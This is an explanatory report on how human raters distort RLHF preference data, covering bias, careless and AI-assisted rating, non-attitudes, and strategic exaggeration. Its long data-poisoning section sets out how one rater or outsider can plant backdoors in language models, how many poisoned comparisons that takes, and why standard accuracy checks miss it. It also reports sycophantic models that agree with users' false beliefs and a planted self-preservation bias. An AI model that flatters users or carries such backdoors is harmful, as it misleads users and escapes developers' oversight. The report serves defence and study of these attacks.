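Even a small bias in raters can have a large effect. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every such pair, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the starting model endorsed the false belief in 20% of its answers, the best policy at β = 0.1 would endorse it in about 65%.

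But agreement can win most comparisons without being rewarded overall, because a few flattering responses that nearly all raters reject can outweigh many that raters mildly prefer. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater is then certain to share the user's belief. Thumbs-up clicks are ratings of this kind, and OpenAI used them to train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. One failed update can't establish the general claim.

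Later measurements suggest the problem is common but far from universal. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model produce several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 medical study in which models complied with illogical requests 100% of the time in the worst case.

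The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough that training doesn't increase sycophancy. In the 55% example, it would be 0.20, which cancels the gap. The developer needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model may learn to agree in subtle ways that the detector misses. The penalty also doesn't remove sycophancy the starting model already had.

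### When fair raters reinforce a bias

Raters can also strengthen a bias that they don't share. A comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why, so if the better-written answers also tend to promote a brand, a reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that promote it.

To demonstrate this, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a small open model to respond in two ways when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half the time it gave good answers that mentioned "AI", and the rest of the time it gave poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then stood in for the raters and ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one *without* "AI" 79% of the time.

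Even so, in 41% of the resulting pairs only the winner contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the loser did. With human raters, the figures were similar, at 36% and 1.3%. After training, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. Related tests covered nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a wish for self-preservation. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a batch made each of them more common.

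No screening of raters would have prevented this, because matched pairs would have shown that the raters were fair. Matched pairs did reveal the problem in the reward model, which scored the version with "AI" higher 77% of the time. But even reward models that pass this test can make the keyword more common. When the researchers used four outside reward models that had passed, the keyword still appeared more often as they chose from larger batches, because the better answers contained it. A developer would therefore have to watch the model's output as well.

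The known remedies helped little. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but lost much of the improvement in quality. Repeating the whole process with fresh ratings suppressed the keyword only in the fifth round, and also reduced quality.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Even when the biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the bias did not grow. The most promising fix is therefore to give raters good answers both with and without the suspect feature, provided the developer knows which feature to suspect.

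### Exclude the rater or correct the ratings?

Excluding a biased rater makes sense when the bias is extreme. If a rater marks every comment about group G as hateful, those ratings contain no information about which comments are worse. Ben's ratings do contain this information, because he can still tell a mild insult to G from a vicious one, and excluding him would lose it.

Excluding people for their attitudes is riskier than excluding them for their ratings. Attitudes can correlate with politics or other characteristics, so a cut-off on a questionnaire could make the pool less representative. People can also lie on a questionnaire if they know a job depends on their answers. Someone prejudiced against one group may still judge recipes or computer code well.

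Correction keeps the ratings and removes the estimated lean. In the hate speech model, the developer trains on θ, the estimated hatefulness of each comment, instead of on the raw labels. Comparisons need a different adjustment. General severity drops out, because even a rater who dislikes everything has to choose one of two answers. A lean remains whenever only one answer has the suspect feature, and the developer can add it to the Bradley-Terry formula:

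log-odds that rater j prefers A to B = (r_A − r_B) + b_j × (z_A − z_B)

Here z is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and b_j is the rater's lean towards it. The developer estimates everything together and then trains the policy on r alone. As before, this corrects only for differences between raters. If all raters lean the same way, the lean ends up in r.

If raters share a bias, the solution is better instructions or different raters. Telling raters about the dialect reduced the bias in the 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues. Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe reminding raters that their opinions may influence their labels, and asking them how most other raters would label an item. Asking about other raters made labels more consistent in an earlier study, but it would also preserve any prejudice that most raters share.

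All of these methods need someone to decide which features should not matter. Sachdeva and colleagues want majority raters to move towards the sensitivity of the minority being insulted, because the minority has experience that others lack. That argument is reasonable, but it is not a statistical result, since their data show white raters also giving somewhat higher hate ratings to comments about their own group. A developer who adjusts only one group is making a moral choice and should say so.

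Asking the people affected is a sensible start, because their preferences may differ from what a developer expects. Mire and colleagues object that reward models steer conversations towards standard English, but they also cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A developer who assumed that every chatbot should copy the user's dialect could end up removing a preference for standard English that many of those users share.

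## Careless raters, missing opinions and answers written by machines

Biased raters read the answers, but some raters barely do because they only want to finish the item and be paid. Others read the answers in full but have no opinion to report. These two groups can produce the same ratings, even though only the raters who rush have the wrong goal.

### Why rushing pays

Paying raters per item rewards speed. Suppose a comparison pays $1.50. A rater who takes the six minutes needed to read both answers properly earns $15 an hour, while one who clicks after a minute earns $90. Rushing loses her money only if the chance of dismissal, multiplied by the income she would lose, exceeds the extra earnings. A rater who expects the work to end soon has little future income to lose, so the threat of dismissal is unlikely to deter her.

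Many projects do disappear. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about people who train AI, follows a former content writer given the pseudonym Katya. She joined the training-data company Mercor and had to install monitoring software on her computer. Her first project stopped after two days, and a manager later announced it was over. The next offer, to judge chatbot conversations, came on a Sunday evening with a briefing due 45 minutes later. Afraid of losing this job too, she worked until she had to sleep. She liked the work and wanted to do it well, but few people judge carefully at the end of such a shift.

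Hourly pay weakens the incentive to rush, but a time limit can restore it. If an employer pays for four minutes and a task takes six, a careful rater gives up a third of her hourly wage. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, whose median wage was $15 an hour. More than half of those given an estimated completion time for their tasks felt it was often too short for accurate work. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. These answers suggest why workers might rush, but don't show how many do.

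Distressing material gives raters another reason to stop reading. One person Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed found labelling hate speech so exhausting that they left the computer about every half hour. A rater with a quota may not be able to take such breaks and may skim instead.

The harm a careless rater does depends on how she chooses between answers she hasn't read. Suppose 70% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a fifth of all raters click at random. A's share of the votes falls to 66% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5). With β = 0.1 and equal starting odds, the best policy still produces A about 760 times as often as B, down from 4,800 times.

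Suppose the careful raters are evenly split, and the careless fifth always pick the longer answer because they take length as a sign of effort. The longer answer gets 60% of the votes, and the best policy favours it by about 58 to 1. A shared habit is much worse than random clicking. The developer can cancel a habit of clicking on the left by shuffling the answers' positions, but shuffling doesn't remove a bias towards longer answers.

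### Raters with nothing to report

Survey researchers have studied missing opinions since the 1960s. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply the idea of non-attitudes to RLHF, cite a 1964 study by Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On some issues, their answers were essentially random. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

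Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

| Type | What the rating reflects | Typical sign | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | Wild swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with the wording | Ask the question better and interpret the answer with caution |
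| Measurement artifact | A problem with the task, such as confusion about the scale | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Scores stay similar across time and wording | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

The researchers measured how often people contradict themselves by counting cases where one person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They used PRISM, the dataset of conversations with 21 language models, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Scores conflicted in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

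Both percentages include some ratings that may be sensible. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers. The answers in the other 71 differed, so one may have been better. A wider search of 43,933 PRISM pairs found a rate of 54.9%, probably because it included many more pairs of different answers.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other. By their scoring, about 106 of the 240 conflicts came from people who were right to rate the more harmful request clearly higher. The other three pairs differed only in wording, so they give a fairer estimate. For these, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

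Some raters give very different scores to identical or similar items. One PRISM participant saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

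The greeting is one of 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one artifact, the model had only repeated the prompt, and a rater scored that answer 1 one time and 47 another.

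The researchers chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the split does not show how common non-attitudes are in general. The label also depended partly on the type of content. For example, a large swing in ratings of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives raters little to have an opinion about.

The greeting's scores may also simply reflect the answers shown beside it. PRISM participants could compare several models at once, so a plain greeting might score 100 beside three bad answers and 10 beside three better ones. Such scores would mislead a developer who trained on the raw numbers, but the comparisons behind them could still be sound.

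### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict on what is harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance in random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do in general. Raters below the median ratio, the more consistent half, scored requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than those above it. That figure is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's abstract presents it as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters. Since the groups are about equal in size, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

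The researchers then simulated majority votes by panels of five, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They report that removing inconsistent raters flips the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results list 17 flips when only consistent raters vote and 11 when only inconsistent raters do. The 17 flips are about 11% of PluriHarms' 150 prompts, and the 18.6% figure appears to add the two counts together.

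The ratio also may not measure inconsistency. Someone who scores a mild privacy request differently from a severe one gets a higher ratio than someone who scores both 100, even though the first rater is paying closer attention.

A ceiling effect could also produce part of the gap. Suppose a lenient rater scores five requests in one theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five other requests 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict rater puts all ten in the same order but scores each one 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100, so the three worst requests in the theme all get 100. For that theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 0.27 and the strict rater's is 0.12. The strict rater looks more than twice as consistent only because scores can't go above 100.

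Dividing by each rater's own variation does not remove this effect. Ratings cannot go below zero, which can have the opposite effect on mild requests, so the net effect in PluriHarms is uncertain. A cleaner test would have people rate the same requests twice, using requests they score near the middle of the scale.

Demographics, politics, religion and psychological measures barely predicted the ratio among 97 raters. About half of the variation these traits left unexplained was between themes, and only about a ninth was between raters. Developers therefore can't solve the problem of inconsistency by recruiting a different kind of person. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, which makes sense because someone can read carefully and still have no opinion. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent ratings would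 improve a reward model.

### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

Most RLHF data consists of comparisons, which may be easier to make than scores out of 100, but people change their minds about comparisons too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. We would expect this rate if people chose their usual favourite four times out of five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

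When people first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With so few comparisons the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to doubt counting slight and strong preferences equally. Descriptive questions may get more consistent answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were in meaning on a five-point scale, and repeated their exact score in 19 of 24 cases.

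Offering a tie lets people report that they have no preference. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed fairly well. An interface without ties, like the one in Anthropic's early work, would have recorded each of those ties as a preference.

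### Layout, order and distress

If people form opinions on the spot, the layout of the screen can influence those opinions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets. The share marked as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%, depending on the layout. It was lowest when both questions were on one screen, which the researchers suspect is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks.

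They then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. The models trained on one-screen labels were the worst at predicting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 77% compared with 79% to 80% for the others. Models were also worse at predicting the offensive-language labels that raters gave in a second pass through their tweets, perhaps because the raters were tired by then. These models sort tweets into categories, so the effect on a reward model could be larger or smaller.

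Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that distress might change the preferences of many raters at once, which they call "rater state shift". They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour immediate, unconditional comfort over answers that move on to practical help. One person interviewed by Hettiachchi and colleagues did say that their mood could determine whether they called a tweet hate speech. One rater's bad day would average out across a large pool, but a month of prompts about suicide could push many raters in the same direction.

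Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the share of raters who prefer the comforting answer as

observed share = normal share + f × δ

where f is the fraction of ratings that people make under strain and δ is how far strain changes their preference. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. At β = 0.1, that small change would make the trained model favour the comforting answer by about 3.3 to 1.

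Adding raters who work under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it would add less information than a developer might expect. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters, because people in the same group give similar answers.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and no one has yet measured the effect in people who compare chatbot answers. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators. A direct test would need each rater's history to check whether the preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. A chatbot's warmth would not be enough evidence by itself, since the company may have intended it.

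### Spam at Scale AI and chatbots at OpenAI

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts the main claims of a 2025 investigation by the magazine Inc. into Scale AI's work for Google. According to internal documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 a programme that was supposed to employ experts was flooded with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. A former manager said that nobody verified contributors' degrees, and that Scale once sent 800 spammers to the manager's team. Many spammers got paid, and some who were caught came back by disguising their location.

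Scale's memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from entire countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. That would exclude honest raters along with the spammers and make the pool less representative. Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data, so it is unclear how much of the spam, if any, Google used in training.

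In a later case, the raters used AI. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time". A contractor who provided what appeared to be a termination letter told Cox, "I felt no joy in the work". Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said it prohibits language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

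Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for signs of chatbot use, such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Their instructions forbid detection software on the grounds that it is unreliable. Wording can reveal that a chatbot wrote a critique, but a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and copies its choice leaves little trace, because a click on A or B contains no wording to check.

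Neither case shows how common the practice is among raters. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. Earlier studies estimated that roughly a third of crowdworkers use language models for writing. Raters who only click may use them less often, since clicking is already quick.

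### What a model learns from a machine's rating

On questions with a right answer, a rater who secretly uses a chatbot could improve the data, because the chatbot may be more accurate than a rushed person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the coders less.

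But a chatbot tends to make the same choice every time, so its errors don't cancel out. Suppose careful raters are evenly split between A and B, and 30% of the pool secretly consults a chatbot that always picks A. A then gets 65% of the votes, and at β = 0.1 the best policy favours it by about 490 to 1. If the same 30% had clicked at random, the split would have stayed even.

A model can influence raters' labels even when they don't hand over the whole job. In an experiment with 410 people, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing raters a model's suggested labels moved their own labels towards the model's. The raters also became more confident, but no faster. Testing a model against such labels partly compares it with itself, and when the researchers used them to evaluate models, some scores rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

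Developers lose the most from machine-written answers when they want to know what people value. For example, a religious rater hired to balance secular preferences may paste a question about grief into a chatbot and submit its secular preference instead of her own.

Raters secretly using AI is also worse than a developer openly choosing AI feedback. A developer who knows which model did the rating can test it for bias and compare its ratings with people's. If the raters hide it, the developer pays human rates for a machine's judgment and may then use the same contaminated ratings to check its AI judges. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a model that judges answers can pass its own tendencies to a model that never learned from the original raters. If contractors use an older chatbot to rate its successor, the successor may inherit the older one's faults even though the developer paid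 people to catch them.

Some raters give bad ratings on purpose. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about trying to sabotage the training by either choosing at random or picking the worst answer. The contractor was not sure that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too.

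## Raters who poison the data on purpose

That contractor's doubt was reasonable. Suppose 299 of 300 raters judge the same kind of question carefully, and 70% of them prefer answer A. If the remaining rater always votes for B, A's share of the votes falls from 70% to 69.8%. At β = 0.1, the best policy still favours A by about 4,300 to 1, compared with 4,800 to 1 without the saboteur. With ten saboteurs among the 300, it would favour A by about 1,600 to 1.

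Data poisoning means deliberately supplying training data that makes the trained model behave as the supplier wants. Intent separates it from carelessness, prejudice, and exaggerating an honest opinion to make it count for more. Unlike a tired rater, a poisoner chooses where to put her bad ratings, and a careful one concentrates them. Her most ambitious aim is a backdoor, unwanted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is in the prompt. The model then behaves normally for everyone who doesn't know the cue.

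What she can achieve depends on which parts of the data she controls.

| Who | Chooses the prompt | Writes the answers | Gives the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired rater who only labels | No | No | Yes |
| Hired rater who also writes prompts | Yes | No | Yes |
| User who clicks approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outsider who plants a public dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A malicious rater who only labels responses can't choose her prompts, and on common subjects honest labels outnumber hers. On a rare subject, hers may be the majority by chance, for example if the dataset has only five comparisons about a rare medicine and she rates three of them. A rater who also writes prompts doesn't need that luck, because she can invent a subject that nobody else rates and supply every label on it. Honest ratings of similar prompts still offer some protection, since the reward model generalizes from them,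 but none directly contradict hers.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) shows that the same number of poisoned examples has a larger effect when the attacker has more access to the training data. In this MIT experiment, the researchers put 200 examples promoting a false claim about an invented animal into a training set of 2,000, and used it to train a model with 7 billion parameters. When the attacker could write the training examples directly, the model picked the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. When the attacker was an ordinary user who could only write prompts and click approval or disapproval, the model picked the false claim in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5% before the attack, and its open-ended answers were unaffected.

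### Can one rater reach the training data?

A hired rater can easily put poisoned data into the training set, since supplying training data is the job. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of Anthropic's data, or about 4% each on average. The same person wrote the prompt and chose between the answers. Anthropic evaluated these 20 people mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and not on whether they chose the right answers, so a saboteur who wrote interesting conversations would have passed.

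Users are in a weaker position to poison the data. Companies do train on users' clicks, as the withdrawn GPT-4o update showed, but they may filter those clicks in ways outsiders can't see. Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

Newer training methods also give raters less data to poison. When a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, training uses no preference labels. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, therefore consider this kind of training essentially robust to poisoned preferences. It doesn't work for tone, politics or advice, where no program can check the answer.

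There is no publicly documented case of a hired rater deliberately changing how a released model behaves. The closest is the attempted sabotage that the contractor described to Cox, and there is no evidence that it worked. The spammers in Scale AI's programme wanted money rather than influence over a model. A successful backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, describe infiltration by contractors as possible but say its feasibility is "less well studied" than the poisoning of public web pages.

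### How many bad examples does it take?

Early experiments suggested that a malicious rater would have to poison quite a lot of the data to backdoor a model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assumed a hired rater who writes prompts as well as rating answers, and who wants to plant a cue that makes the model comply with any harmful request. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 200, was enough to corrupt the reward model alone. On prompts with the cue, its accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell from 73% to about 42%, which is worse than guessing.

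But the finished model still behaved safely. Changing its behaviour required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, though 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to one narrow topic. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to this attack and thought poisoning 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They suggested that RLHF tolerates wrong labels, planted or not, because it already has to cope with raters who often disagree. They tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and assumed that nobody checked the labels and that both training stages used the same prompts.

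Later work on noisy labels fits that explanation. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed randomly chosen labels in the HH-RLHF data and measured the gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the gap in a small reward model, while a larger one required 33%. Errors concentrated on close calls did far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones, so a model that tolerates random errors may not tolerate deliberate ones.

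Poisoning the data is hardest for a rater who only labels. Two recent papers study this kind of attacker. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls it arguably the most realistic kind, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) observes that changing a preference label affects the trained model less directly and less predictably than changing a numerical reward.

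In an earlier test, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reversed 5% of the labels to make a model long-winded. The model then gave longer answers than an unpoisoned model 73% of the time, compared with 57% when the researchers took less care in choosing which labels to reverse. Their attacker could see the entire dataset, whereas a real rater sees only her own queue. Longer answers are also a fairly minor harm, although the extra length costs money to produce.

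An outsider who plants data has much more control. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to two public datasets so that a model would praise or criticise a chosen company or group. The additions equalled 1% to 5% of the original data. The study counted an attempt as successful if the chosen opinion appeared in at least 10% of answers, and 18 of 24 attempts succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. The study attacked only one language model, with 11 billion parameters, and trained it by repeatedly keeping the best of several answers instead of by full reinforcement learning.

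Sanderson and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest another reason why Rando and Tramèr's attack needed so much data. The researchers separately poisoned the example answers a model learns from first and the comparisons it learns from later. Poisoning 2% of the examples that teach refusal, about 90 in all, planted a working backdoor, but training on clean comparisons then reduced its success to near zero. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons alone also achieved almost nothing. Poisoning both produced a backdoor that worked in the larger models but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

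A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model produces. A well-behaved language model almost never gives a harmful answer, so a corrupted reward model has nothing to reinforce until poisoned examples have taught the language model to produce one. Rando and Tramèr had put their poisoned data into the first stage too. They say the attack works without poisoning that stage, which is hard to reconcile with the later result, though the two teams used different models and measures of success.

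The combined attack also needs one attacker, or a coordinated group, at both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two independent attackers with different cues, the attacks did not reinforce each other, and neither had much effect under reinforcement learning. DPO was easier to poison, and poisoning 2% of the comparisons was enough on its own.

### What one user's clicks can change

Hillel and colleagues then tested false financial news and insecure code, again with an ordinary user's access and 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000.

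| What the user promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 51% to 65% (5% before) | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The open-ended results matter more, because people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. In those results, poisoning had no effect for the invented animal or the financial news, even when 40% of the examples were bad. The false claims appeared in 16% of answers in a preliminary test, but only when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, and no single user of a popular chatbot supplies half of its feedback.

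The insecure code is more worrying. The formula for the best policy suggests that it spread so easily because it is much easier for clicks to strengthen something the model already does than to teach it something new. If training multiplied an answer's starting odds by 1,000, an insecure habit that appeared in 10% of the model's code would then appear in about 99%, while a false claim that appeared once in a million answers would still appear only about once in a thousand.

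The results above come from a training method that learns from approval or disapproval of single answers. With DPO, the effects were much smaller, at about 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers call the two methods comparable, which seems to overstate the attack's effect with DPO.

### Does the number matter, or the share?

A large dataset offers protection if an attacker must corrupt a fixed share of it, but not if she needs only a fixed number of bad examples. A rater who spends six minutes on each comparison could supply 250 bad ones in just over three working days. Supplying 5% of a million comparisons would take her about two and a half years of full-time work.

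Souly and colleagues found strong evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data in the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. They planted documents that would make a model produce gibberish after a cue. With 250 documents, the attack worked on every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it failed. They found the same pattern when they trained finished models on example answers, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

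In both cases the model learned by imitating text, but a rater's preferences work differently. Rando and Tramèr found that training twice on data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than training once on data with 5%, although the two passes included more poisoned prompts in total. They concluded that the share of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts. Hillel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for clicks. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. That test used multiple-choice questions, on which their attack looked strongest.

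The evidence therefore suggests that the number of bad examples matters more than their share when a model imitates text, and perhaps when it learns directly from clicks. For RLHF with a reward model, the little evidence there is suggests that the share matters more. Running the full RLHF process several times, with the same number of bad comparisons but more honest ones each time, would settle the question, but none of these teams did so.

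### Do checks miss the poison?

The most common check on a reward model, its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, misses poisoned data almost completely. Rando and Tramèr's smaller reward model scored 73% on ordinary comparisons before they poisoned a tenth of its data and 74% after. Baumgärtner and colleagues also saw no loss of accuracy. Even random errors are hard to detect this way. Wu found that reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

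Wu also describes an accident with UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A scoring bug marked the wrong answer as preferred in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by reading the data months after its release. If an error that large can go unnoticed for months, a few hundred deliberate errors can too.

Comparing raters with each other doesn't help much in catching deliberate poisoning. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. If an otherwise typical rater reversed one judgment in 20, her agreement would fall to 61.7%. Telling that drop from chance would take second opinions on more than 5,000 of her comparisons.

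However, none of these experiments tested an attack against people who were looking for one. Wang and colleagues point out that unusual cue words make poisoned examples easy to find. Wu's statistical tests also detected random corruption at every level from 10% upwards, but they required either data known to be clean or several separately trained models, which developers don't usually have.

A single malicious rater who only labels responses can probably do little to a large model. The threat is credible if she also writes prompts, supplies several percent of the ratings on some subject, and works for a developer that uses DPO or trains on her example answers as well as her ratings.

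### Limiting what one person can do

The simplest defence is to cap how much data each rater contributes. If no rater may supply more than 0.5% of the comparisons, ten people would have to act together to supply 5%. But under this cap, Anthropic would have needed at least 200 raters and would have lost most of the work of its 20 most productive. An overall cap also doesn't protect rare topics, so developers need to limit each person's share of the ratings within each topic as well. Both limits have to apply to people rather than accounts, because some of the spammers Scale caught returned under new accounts.

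Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. If a developer assigns prompts at random among 100 raters and one is a saboteur, honest raters will rate about 99% of her prompts. Their ratings then teach the model to behave properly even when her cue is present. A developer can't separate the two roles when users click to rate answers to their own prompts, but can ask someone else to rate a sample of those answers before training on them.

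Developers should also record who supplied every prompt, answer and rating. This doesn't stop an attack, but developers who find one can remove everything the attacker contributed and train again. The record has to be secure against tampering, and asking raters to confirm it is not enough. Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers, then showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials. With a public dataset, the record may identify only the uploader, which is a good reason to prefer a trusted source for the comparisons that train a reward model.

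Using different data for different training stages makes an attack harder still. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a reward model trained on clean data rarely selected the planted opinions until they appeared in most of the language model's answers. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training suppressed a backdoor from the earlier stage, which also supports separating the data. The data must also come from different people, or one attacker can still reach both stages.

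Filtering out suspicious examples has worked less well. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons that their reward model fit worst. This reduced how often the poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably removed honest ratings of difficult cases along with the poisoned ones.

Developers need to test the finished model whatever they do during training, because two stages that each look safe can be dangerous together. Souly and colleagues recommend searching for backdoors after training, and found that further training on clean data weakens them, though slowly and unevenly. The tester doesn't know the cue that triggers a backdoor, but a rater can plant a cue only by putting it in her own data. A developer with good records can therefore run each large contributor's prompts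 through the finished model and compare its answers with those of a model trained without that person's contributions.

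## Raters who exaggerate to get their way

Strategic misreporting means misstating one's preferences to get a model closer to what one wants. Raters who do this can distort the model even though, unlike saboteurs, they don't want it to behave badly. They expect that honest ratings would produce a model that suits them less.

The simplest way for a rater to sway the result is to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. Two of them give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If all three are honest, the average is 5. If the third rater gives a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, closer to the 3 she thinks is right. The developer can't tell whether her 0 is sincere.

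### Lying about second place

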